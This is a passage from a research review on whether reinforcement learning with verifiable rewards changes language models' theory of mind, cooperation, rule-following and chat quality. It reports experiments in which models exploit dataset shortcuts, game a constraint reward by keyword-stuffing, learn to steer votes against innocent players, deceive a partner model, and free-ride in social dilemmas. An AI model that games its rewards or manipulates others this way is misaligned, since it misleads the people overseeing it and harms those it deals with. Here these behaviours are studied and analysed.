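Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the same strange pattern and a likely cause. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, they report that a single rule answers 95 percent of Hi-ToM questions and 99 percent of third- and fourth-order ones. For example, when asked where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks the ball is, a model can ignore Ben and Carl and name where the ball was when Anna left the room. A model that learns this rule will do best on the third- and fourth-order questions, which are meant to be the hardest.

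They then checked eight popular datasets. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules for answering the questions, ran each rule as a program, and flagged a dataset if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for links between the correct answers and superficial features such as the length of an option. Four datasets failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. OpenToM, which Sarangi and Salam had used for testing, passed. Shortcuts that worked on their training data therefore did not work on this test, and any training method might have failed under those conditions.

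To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, Zhong and colleagues trained the same 7B model with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning. RLVR on ExploreToM raised the model's score on that dataset from 62.0 to 94.3 percent and lowered its score on Hi-ToM from 43.6 to 35.3 percent. Supervised fine-tuning had almost exactly the same effect. They then repeated the comparison with OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts. RLVR improved the model's scores on two datasets it had not trained on, from 67.5 to 70.4 percent on ToMATO, a set of conversations, and from 62.0 to 71.0 percent on ExploreToM. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8 percent and barely changed the ExploreToM score.

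Small edits to the stories gave a similar result. When Zhong and colleagues changed a word such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer flipped, accuracy on OpenToM fell by 7.9 points for the RLVR model and 17.1 points for the supervised fine-tuned model. The RLVR model evidently relied more on the facts that determined the answer.

This is a serious problem for the claim that RLVR can only teach shortcuts. It supports the weaker claim that models trained with RLVR will learn a shortcut when the data contains one, which is still worrying for anyone training models on games. Zhong and colleagues could audit a list of questions by running simple rules on it, but a long negotiation between agents contains many more regularities, and few people would think to look for all of them.

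An earlier result that seems more favourable fits the same explanation. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Hi-ToM-style stories and ExploreToM, and its 7B model rose from 54.7 to 74.0 percent on ToMi, which it had not trained on. But ToMi also consists of template stories about moved objects, and it was the fourth dataset that Zhong and colleagues flagged. Supervised fine-tuning on answers without any reasoning reached 80.9 percent on ToMi.

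How much reasoning the models wrote before answering depended on their size. A model with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its responses by 88 percent during RLVR while its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled, so it ended up writing almost no reasoning. The 7B models continued to write at length. Lu and colleagues gave one 7B model's reasoning, without its concluding sentence, to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5 to 77.3 percent. The reasoning clearly contained something useful, but it might have been either an account of what each character knew or just a note of where the object was when the right person left.

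### More reliable, or better at a familiar pattern?

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) argues that RLVR makes a model's existing social understanding more reliable, while accepting that it may add no new understanding. The paper draws on earlier work in which RLVR helped models more efficiently find solutions that their base models could already reach. If a model sometimes tracks beliefs correctly and sometimes gets distracted, getting it to track them correctly more often would still be valuable.

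De Haan and colleagues tested several large reasoning models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. Developers train such models, usually with RLVR, to write out long reasoning before answering. Claude's reasoning could be switched off, and it got everything right on the tests based on Sally and Anne both with and without it. On true-or-false questions about stories with several layers of belief, Claude scored 100 percent with reasoning and 92 percent without. The gap was wider on 14 questions the researchers had written to throw models off, where Claude scored 10 out of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. In one example, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. It corrected itself when asked why, which shows that it had the ability but had not used it in its first answer.

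On two of the seven kinds of modified story, no model was fully successful. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Adu will see the flower as soon as he walks in. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. But the error looks just as much like a learned pattern misapplied, as the shortcut view predicts.

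De Haan and colleagues cite earlier benchmark results from Kim and colleagues that raise the same doubt. One benchmark includes characters with false beliefs and characters with true ones. When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned for longer, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5 to 99.5 percent, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5 to 28.5 percent, so its average stayed at 64.0 percent. It apparently became more likely to answer as if characters were mistaken, without getting better at identifying which ones were. The larger o1 model did not show this trade-off with longer reasoning, though it was also far more accurate on false beliefs than on true ones.

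The robustness argument is plausible, but these experiments can't establish it. De Haan and colleagues did not train any models. Claude with its reasoning switched off has still gone through all of its developer's training, so the comparison measures the benefit of reasoning before answering, not the effect of RLVR. Even if they are right, greater reliability would help cooperation only where cooperating is already how the model gets a good score.

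### Winning as a training signal

Answering questions about stories is very different from dealing with other people. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models by having them play six games with hidden roles or hidden knowledge. One player was the model being trained, and fixed models played the others. The model received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

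Learning was unstable. In Werewolf, the learner's average reward peaked at 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it hardly changed. In Avalon, where players vote on who goes on missions and hidden evil players try to make the missions fail, the reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the run. Secret Hitler gave the best result, with a final reward of about 0.63, perhaps because its elections and policies leave clearer evidence of who is on which side. He and colleagues report a more favourable result in similar games.

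One reward for a whole game is a poor guide to what a player should have said. Suppose one perceptive remark raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, which would be a lot for a single sentence in a long discussion. For that difference to be twice its standard error, we would need about 800 games with the remark and 800 without it. Whether the team wins also depends on other players' mistakes. A program that instead checks whether the model has correctly named the evil players scores each guess directly.

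Zhang and colleagues gave models partial transcripts of games and rewarded them for inferring the hidden roles. Between early and late training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. Models from other families improved too, mostly by less. These figures come from the training runs, not a held-out test. Avalon also has more good players than evil ones, so a model can gain accuracy by guessing that everyone is good. In a five-player game with two evil players, that alone would score 0.6. But accuracy improved more for later missions, when there was more evidence, which suggests that the model had learned to use the evidence.

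One role did improve steadily when only winning was rewarded. The Assassin in Avalon can win an otherwise lost game by naming Merlin, a player on the good side who has secret knowledge, so the result for this role often depends on a single inference. The trained Assassin contributed little to discussions beyond short, agreeable replies, because most conversation didn't affect its score, and it saved its effort for the final guess. This illustrates the view that models learn the task that is rewarded and not a general disposition to cooperate.

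Zhang and colleagues also rewarded models for influencing others. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins by protecting him. The Minion earned a higher reward when other players voted for an innocent player it had targeted. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of votes for the target rose by about 12 points. A verifiable reward can evidently teach a model to get innocent players voted out, but they did not test whether models use that skill outside the game.

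Combining the rewards for inference and influence over whole games worked much better, raising the good side's win rate in nine-player Werewolf from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent, although winning was not the main reward. The trained model then won between 72 and 96 of 100 games against each of nine opposing models, so it had not just learned the habits of one opponent. However, it controlled all the good players at once, and copies of one model may find it unusually easy to understand and trust each other. An agent working with strangers' agents would not have that advantage. The tests also used new opponents in the same game, which is the narrowest kind of transfer.

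### Following rules that a program can check

Instructions such as "mention this word at least three times" are a very simple kind of norm, and a program can check whether a model has followed them. Developers commonly test this with IFEval, a benchmark of 25 such constraints. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned those 25 and little else. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, for a new benchmark called IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 percent on IFBench, while many models scored above 80 percent on IFEval.

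They then used GRPO to train Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the IFEval constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The results include AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge rates answers to ordinary requests:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench (new constraints) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
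| With an added preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

A gain of 19 points on constraints the model had never seen is real transfer, because a model that had only memorised its training constraints would not show it. Models generalised better when they trained on more kinds of constraint and on several at once. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a model on length ranges such as 20 to 40 sentences, then tested it on ranges outside these. It did worse than a model whose training had included the test range.

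But the quality of the answers fell. Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge how well each response answered the request without its constraint, and it rated the responses the model gave before training higher. In an extreme case, a user asked how a flower shop should set its prices to maximize profit, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold type and never addressed the flower shop. The training reward only covered the constraints, so this response could still score well on several of them.

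The repair was to add a general reward model, which scores how well a response answers the prompt, and to give a bonus only when a response both met the constraints and scored well. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but the score on new constraints fell from 44.6 to 30, which removed most of the gain. The two runs also differed in other ways, including the number of attempts per prompt, so the repair may have caused only part of that drop.

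The result for norm-following is mixed. Models can learn to obey checkable rules beyond the ones they practised, but this training made the model worse at following a rule with its purpose in mind, as a considerate person does. For example, a user who asks for five mentions of a keyword presumably still wants an answer.

### Results the view must explain, and larger models

Anyone who thinks RLVR teaches only the task has to explain the gains on new constraints, the improvement on ToMATO after training on clean data, and the drop in harmful actions that *Pedagogical Games* found after training on numbers alone. The first two are fairly easy to explain, because the new tests closely resemble the training and measure skill. The drop in harmful actions is much harder to explain as a shortcut, unless the model became more passive.

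The failure of theory of mind to transfer doesn't show that a cooperative disposition would also fail to transfer. Questions about where Sally will look for her marble involve no temptation to be selfish, and a model that answers them badly may still be generous. Tracking nested beliefs probably requires a model to learn a new procedure, or at least to use an existing one much more reliably, whereas cooperating more may only require it to act on concepts it already has.

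It is also unclear how far these results apply to large models, because almost all of the training experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Model size affected the results in some of them. After RLVR, Zhong and colleagues' 7B model scored 89.1 percent on OpenToM and their 3B model scored 83.0 percent, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments only the smaller models stopped writing out their reasoning. A larger model is more likely to have a workable understanding of other people before training starts, which RLVR can reinforce instead of a shortcut.

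But larger models can find the shortcuts too. On ExploreToM, the 3B and 7B models reached almost the same score, 93.2 and 94.3 percent, and both got worse on Hi-ToM. Zhong and colleagues used an advanced language model to discover most of the shortcuts in their audit. The low IFBench scores of leading models in 2025 also suggest that size alone did not prevent narrow learning, although the new constraints were harder as well as unfamiliar. Flawed training data is therefore likely to teach large models shortcuts as well. The flat OpenToM scores are much weaker evidence about large models, because they come from one 7B model trained on three datasets that all had shortcuts.

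## The case that training for correct answers makes models less cooperative

RLVR makes models better at the careful calculation that mathematics problems require. The concern is that models will also carefully calculate their own payoffs in social dilemmas and conclude that they should defect. On this view, the effects of RLVR extend well beyond the training tasks, but they are harmful.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game. Four players each keep 100 points or contribute them to a project, which doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among the four. Keeping the points earns a player 50 more whatever the others do, but if all four keep their points, each ends up with 100 instead of the 200 they would get if everyone contributed.

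The calculation is correct, but it gives no weight to the other players' points, and training that rewards only correct answers doesn't teach a model to give them any. The title of Li and Shirado's paper comes from an experiment in which people who decided quickly in a similar game were more likely to cooperate, although researchers still dispute what that result means. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes cooperation a language model's default response, which explicit reasoning can then override.

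RLVR could make models less cooperative in two ways. It could make them reason longer before answering, in which case switching the reasoning off should restore cooperation. Or it could change their weights so much that they defect even when they answer immediately.

### Which models free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents, all running the same model, play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two institutions. In one, members could reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost one token and took three from the recipient. The other institution allowed neither. The prompts included the rules but gave the agents no goal.

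The table gives the share of choices in favour of the institution with sanctions, the average contribution out of 20 tokens, and the share of contributions of 5 tokens or fewer, which the researchers counted as free-riding:

| Model | Chose sanctions (%) | Mean contribution | Free-riding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6 | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9 | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5 | 14.3 | 0 |
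| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100 | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| o1-preview | 47.6 | 9.2 | 51.4 |
| o1-mini | 28.0 | 5.4 | 69.3 |

The top four conventional models never free-rode, and each contributed more on average than any reasoning model. Contributions from o1-mini fell over the rounds, eventually to zero. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini persisted when the researchers changed the game's parameters and when they presented it as a story.

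But the reasoning models differ too much for reasoning alone to explain the result. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the institution with sanctions and never free-rode. Its average contribution also rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort, which is the opposite of what this view predicts. The increase is weak evidence, though, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run with very uneven contributions. The o1-preview figures also come from a single run.

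The agents' written justifications fit the view better. o1-mini wrote that nothing in the institution without sanctions could enforce cooperation, so "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing all 20 tokens was a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff".

Llama's argument is doubtful. In a group of seven, the project multiplies each token by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so a contributor directly gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one given. Contributing could still be worthwhile if it brought rewards or encouraged others to contribute, a possibility also raised in Llama's output. But some of the cooperation in conventional models may come from a failure to work out the payoffs. If better reasoning removes that sort of cooperation, the model has corrected a mistake and may never have been disposed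 to cooperate.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Li and Shirado compared a conventional model with a reasoning model from each of four developers, in games played only once. Again, the prompts set no goal. These are the numbers of cooperative choices in 100 trials, without and then with reasoning:

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
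| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

The drops for OpenAI and Google are very large, but each of those rows compares two separately released models, which may differ in much besides reasoning. The Claude row is the only one that compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and there cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 points. Claude also gave away less when it could divide 100 points as it liked, averaging 32 points with reasoning and 41 without. These changes are in the same direction as those for the other developers, but an effect of this size could not explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

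With thinking switched off, Claude still cooperated in nearly every trial. Switching thinking off doesn't undo its training, so whatever RLVR that training included had not made Claude defect by default. DeepSeek-V3 is a different problem for the view, because it defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas despite not being a reasoning model. It contributed an average of 14 of its 20 tokens in the repeated game with sanctions, so the type of game evidently mattered more for DeepSeek-V3 than whether it reasoned at length.

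In another experiment, Li and Shirado changed only the prompt, asking GPT-4o to work through the public goods game in a set number of steps before deciding. Its cooperation rate was 96 percent with one step and 33 percent with fifteen, and most of the drop came by five or six. Because the weights stayed the same, the drop is good evidence that writing out reasoning can itself reduce cooperation.

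The content of those steps matters too. In one trial, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although nobody had asked it to be selfish. GPT-4o seems to have taken a request for analysis to mean analysing its own payoff. It also became much less cooperative when asked to reflect on its first answer and respond again, but that request can easily suggest that the first answer was wrong.

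A selfish model can make other models less cooperative. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate started at 57.5 percent and fell below 50 percent, because GPT-4o reduced its contributions by more than o1 increased its own. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. Comparing the models by individual score would therefore favour o1, even though replacing every GPT-4o with o1 would leave everyone worse off.

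### When models without reasoning defect too

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models almost always defected in social dilemmas played once, whether or not they used reasoning. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o on the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of these one-shot games but free-rode in around 80 percent of public goods games.

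They then changed the rules around each game in four ways that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80 percent after each round and could see their last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see how a new partner had behaved before. In a more detailed version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
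- With mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. A mediator might, for example, cooperate if everyone had delegated and defect otherwise. The models proposed mediators and voted on them.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did, so that a defector would have to compensate the others. The models proposed and chose these too.

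The next table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The second column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps, as they might if users switched to whichever model earned more:

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
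| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, detailed version | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These results complicate the claim that reasoning causes defection. Gemini 3 Flash defected in single games even with its reasoning switched off, and its average payoffs under repetition and mediation were nearly the same with reasoning on or off. When the models cooperated, their written justifications still referred mostly to their own interests. If a contract heavily penalizes defection, the same calculation that led to free-riding will lead to cooperation.

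But Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximize its own points. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a model that follows this instruction correctly will defect, so we can learn little from the experiment about what the models would do without it. The comparison between reasoning and conventional models is also limited, because the researchers asked five of the six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, to write out their thinking first. Only Gemini without reasoning answered directly. GPT-4o had cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study, and the instruction and the written reasoning could together explain why it cooperated less here.

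Tewolde and colleagues speculate instead that conventional models defect because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. If so, models trained without RLVR could have learned to defect by imitating models trained with it, and comparing the two kinds would underestimate RLVR's effect. The instruction to maximize points is a simpler explanation for the defection.

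It's also doubtful that these remedies would help much in open-ended settings. A contract has to specify which actions trigger a payment, and nobody can write one for being considerate in a conversation. The reputation mechanism most resembles working with strangers' agents, and it was the least effective. Under it, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

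### Finding the stage that lowers cooperation

Besides RLVR, reasoning models differ from conventional ones in their training data, the examples they imitate and how developers use human preferences. A better test measures a single model's cooperation after every stage of its training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. It compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after a further stage of preference training or reinforcement learning. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds.

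Most of the decline came before any reinforcement learning. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma where players could see the last 40 rounds, cooperation averaged 54 percent for the base models, 14 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10 percent after the final stage. In a public goods game the figures were 58, 38 and 37 percent. Longer histories also reduced cooperation more after fine-tuning. When players could see 40 past rounds instead of two, average cooperation across six games fell by about 1 point for base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the final stage.

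The base models' cooperation rates may be misleading, however. The smallest model, SmolLM2, cooperated in more than 99 percent of decisions in nearly every game, whatever the payoffs. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, where the cooperative choice is to name a high price, it named close to the lowest price possible. This looks more like a fixed preference for one of the listed options than a willingness to cooperate, so part of the decline in cooperation may just be models starting to respond to the game.

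The comparison that best isolates RLVR involves Nemotron-Cascade, an eight-billion-parameter model for which Nvidia released a copy after every training stage. The table gives average cooperation rates over five games:

| Latest training stage | Single decision (%) | 200 rounds, 40 visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.4 | 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.9 | 45.5 |
| Learned human-preference reward | 55.9 | 38.6 |
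| Following explicit constraints | 67.1 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics | 65.8 | 54.2 |
| Programming | 61.4 | 53.4 |
| Software repair | 62.4 | 52.0 |

The last three stages rewarded correct answers, working code and repairs that resembled a reference solution. Together they lowered cooperation by about 5 points in single decisions and 1 point in repeated play. The drop in repeated play is well within the variation between runs, roughly 3 points. The drop in single decisions exceeds that variation but is far smaller than the 79-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation had risen considerably in the stage before, when the model learned to obey explicit constraints on its responses.

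DeepSeekMath, a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics, became less cooperative by contrast. Its reinforcement learning stage reduced contributions in the public goods game from about 36 to 4 percent. In a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, volunteering fell from 41 to 14 percent. Cooperation fell less, from 82 to 75 percent, in a game where joining a project pays off if enough others join. We would expect this pattern if training on mathematics had made the model better at calculating its own payoff.

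The DeepSeekMath result is the best evidence for the view among these seven families, but it isn't a clean test of RLVR. According to the original *DeepSeekMath* paper, a learned reward model, not a fixed rule, scored the solutions in that stage. The model was also a specialist, whereas Nemotron-Cascade had been through general fine-tuning, preference training and instruction-following before its mathematics training. Those earlier stages may have protected its behaviour in games. Testing this would require training one model on mathematics with and without those stages.

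### Training on the dilemmas themselves

Rewarding a model for its own points in a social dilemma reliably makes it selfish, while training it for correct answers may or may not. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a multi-agent version of GRPO. Each model played against a copy of itself and received its own points as the reward. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

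In a repeated game, two players who always cooperate earn more than two who always defect. Training still leads to defection because the algorithm treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. If the partner currently cooperates whatever the other player does, training favours defection, as in the earlier example with GRPO. The partner is learning the same thing, so both gradually defect more. The loss of reward doesn't show up in any single attempt, because it comes later, when the partner's behaviour has changed.

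One of the games, Trust-and-Split, limits how much players can gain from honesty. In each round, two players divide 10 coins, and each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If they claim too many, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. Together, they score highest by being honest about their hands and giving all 10 coins to the player with the winning hand, which earns 100 points a round, or an average of 50 per player. If both always claim everything, each gets 5 coins and they average (50 + 5) ÷ 2 = 27.5 points.

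Models trained on their own points scored 27.5. They told each other truthfully which hands they had, then both claimed all the coins. Training had left their communication intact but stopped them from using it for mutual benefit. When Piche and colleagues instead rewarded models for the two players' total, the models averaged 49.9 points with each other but only 17.5 against the greedy models, which scored 50.6.

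To get cooperation that greedy players can't exploit, the researchers adapted an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. It adds a term to the ordinary advantage, which measures how much better than expected a move turned out. With its weights set to 1 for simplicity, the formula is:

adjusted advantage = own advantage now + (partner's advantage now × sum of own earlier advantages)

Suppose a generous move lowers the model's advantage by 1 point and raises its partner's by 1.5. If earlier rounds went well for the model and its advantages add up to +2, the adjusted value is −1 + 1.5 × 2 = +2, so training encourages the move. If earlier rounds went badly and its advantages add up to −2, the adjusted value is −1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −4, so training discourages it. The model learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well and not to those who haven't, much as a tit-for-tat player does.

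Models trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other in Trust-and-Split and lost only slightly to greedy ones, 26.2 to 30.0. When another model trained against them to maximize its own points, it learned to cooperate. But a model that trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning, learned to exploit it. The model sometimes claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

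The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed output. The method also needs access to the other player's rewards during training, which a company would rarely have for a stranger's agent. The models that learned to reciprocate also took advantage of partners who always cooperated, earning 134 points to the partners' 103 in a game about dividing several kinds of items.

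Piche and colleagues tested their models in the games they had trained on, so their results don't show whether greed learned there would spread to ordinary conversation. They do confirm that a verifiable reward can train a model out of cooperating when it counts only the model's own points. A reward for solving mathematics problems never favours taking points from someone else, so it doesn't directly discourage cooperation.

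### How selfish learners can end up cooperating

Even a reward based purely on an agent's own points doesn't always lead to defection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents with such a reward to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by varying their partners. The agents were not language models but small sequence models that predict what comes next in a series of moves and rewards. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against simple players whose probabilities of cooperating were set at random. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had.

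Over ten training runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues trace this to a chain of effects, which they reproduced one at a time.

An agent that meets many different partners does best by working out from the first few rounds how each one plays and then adjusting its strategy. When the researchers trained an agent only against the random players, it learned to adapt this way within a single game, without any change to its weights.

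An agent that adjusts this way can be extorted. Suppose an extortioner cooperates 60 percent of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, a partner who always cooperates earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points a round, and one who always defects earns 1. The partner therefore does best by cooperating, and the extortioner then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The researchers froze the adjusting agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the points.

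When two extortioners meet, each makes cooperation more rewarding for the other. When two such agents were trained against each other, both became more cooperative during a game. Training then reinforced the change, so they began later games more cooperatively too. In the mixed population, all of this happens at once. The random players keep every agent adjusting to its partner, which lets other learning agents influence it.

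Removing either condition brought defection back. Agents that trained only with other learning agents had no need to identify their partners, and they defected. Agents also defected when the researchers told them at the start who their partner was. Varied partners therefore help only if agents have to work out who they are playing with.

This may also explain why a different kind of variety failed for Piche and colleagues. Their models played against stored earlier versions of themselves, but still became greedy without the extra term in the formula. Earlier versions of one model are probably too similar for it to learn to adjust to its partner.

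Weis and colleagues argue that their approach should suit language models, which already adapt to their prompts and learn from very diverse data. That is plausible, but they tested only small models in one game with two possible moves, and a conversation offers far more ways to influence a partner. The cooperation they produced also depends on a partner who will respond over many rounds, so an agent that learned to cooperate this way has no incentive to be fair to a stranger it will deal with only once.

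## Whether verifiable rewards worsen conversation, and what repairs it

Choices in a prisoner's dilemma are only indirect evidence of how a model will treat the person it is talking to. Researchers have also tested conversation itself, and critics of RLVR use the results to support three claims that are easy to confuse but call for different remedies. If RLVR fails to improve conversation, developers can add another kind of training. If it damages conversation, they have to change the reward or protect the abilities at risk. If developers neglected conversation while they pursued better mathematics and code, they may only need to spend more effort on it.

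Most of these tests measure whether a response is helpful, not whether a model stays honest or considerate when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. They are therefore better evidence of cooperative skill than of a disposition to cooperate.

### Chat ability after training on mathematics

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) argue that the skills models learn from verifiable rewards do not naturally transfer to everyday requests such as planning meals or outlining an essay. They used WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real users, to test four models trained to reason about mathematics. A model judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 and scores it from −100 (much worse) to +100 (much better). The four models' average scores ranged from −29.8 to 15.8. Four similar-sized models that Bhaskar and colleagues had trained for chat had average scores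 from 31.0 to 50.4.

But most of the mathematics models had learned by imitating the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so their scores say little about RLVR itself. The exception is SimpleRL-Zoo, whose developers applied RLVR on mathematics directly to a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested that base model and several others built on it. AlpacaEval 2 and the creative writing test run from 0 to 100 and also use model judges:

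| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Learned preference reward | 13.4 | 48.4 | 50.7 |
| Learned preference reward, with reasoning | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Developer's own chat version | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |

RLVR on mathematics made the base model much better at all three tests. Almost any training that rewards finished answers will make a base model more useful in a chat, so this doesn't mean that mathematics teaches conversation, but it is hard to call the result damage. Compared with the developer's own chat version, the mathematics model was clearly worse on WildBench, about as good on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly better at creative writing. RLVR on mathematics improved conversation less than training aimed at conversation did, which is the mildest of the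 three claims.

Bhaskar and colleagues got the better scores by keeping the long written reasoning of RLVR models but replacing the rule with a reward model trained on human preferences. For each of about 7,500 requests from real conversations, the model wrote out its reasoning and then a response, and the reward model scored the response.

They did 40 training runs on Llama and Qwen models, using GRPO and two other algorithms. They compared each model that reasoned before answering with one trained on the same reward without reasoning. Reasoning raised scores on the chat tests by 3 to 7 points on average, but one pair of Llama models tied on those tests, and in another pair the model without reasoning wrote better stories.

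The reward improved the score more than the reasoning did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 12.1 on WildBench after fine-tuning without reasoning. Training with the preference reward raised this to 42.0, and adding reasoning brought it to 50.4, above the much larger GPT-4o's 46.2. When the researchers kept the reward but drew the requests from a general mixture with a lot of mathematics, another Llama model's score fell from 38.1 to 22.2. Some of the weakness of RLVR models in chat may therefore come from the requests they are trained on rather than from rule-based scoring.

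A learned reward has its own drawbacks. On IFEval, the test of simple checkable constraints, the Llama model's score fell from 72.3 to 57.1 during the stage with the preference reward. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has difficulty detecting whether a response has obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas". Pyatkin and colleagues had found the reverse, a model that obeyed more constraints but gave worse answers. Results also depend heavily on the choice of reward model. With a weaker one, the same recipe scored −5.9 on WildBench instead of 38.1.

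### Answering before asking

The best argument that RLVR worsens conversation is that it may teach models to guess when a request leaves something out, as real users' requests often do. Mathematics problems used for training normally contain everything needed to solve them, so a model earns no reward for asking a question. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, answering correctly six times, answering wrongly once and asking for clarification once. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and gives both the wrong answer and the question −1.73, so it discourages asking as strongly as answering wrongly.

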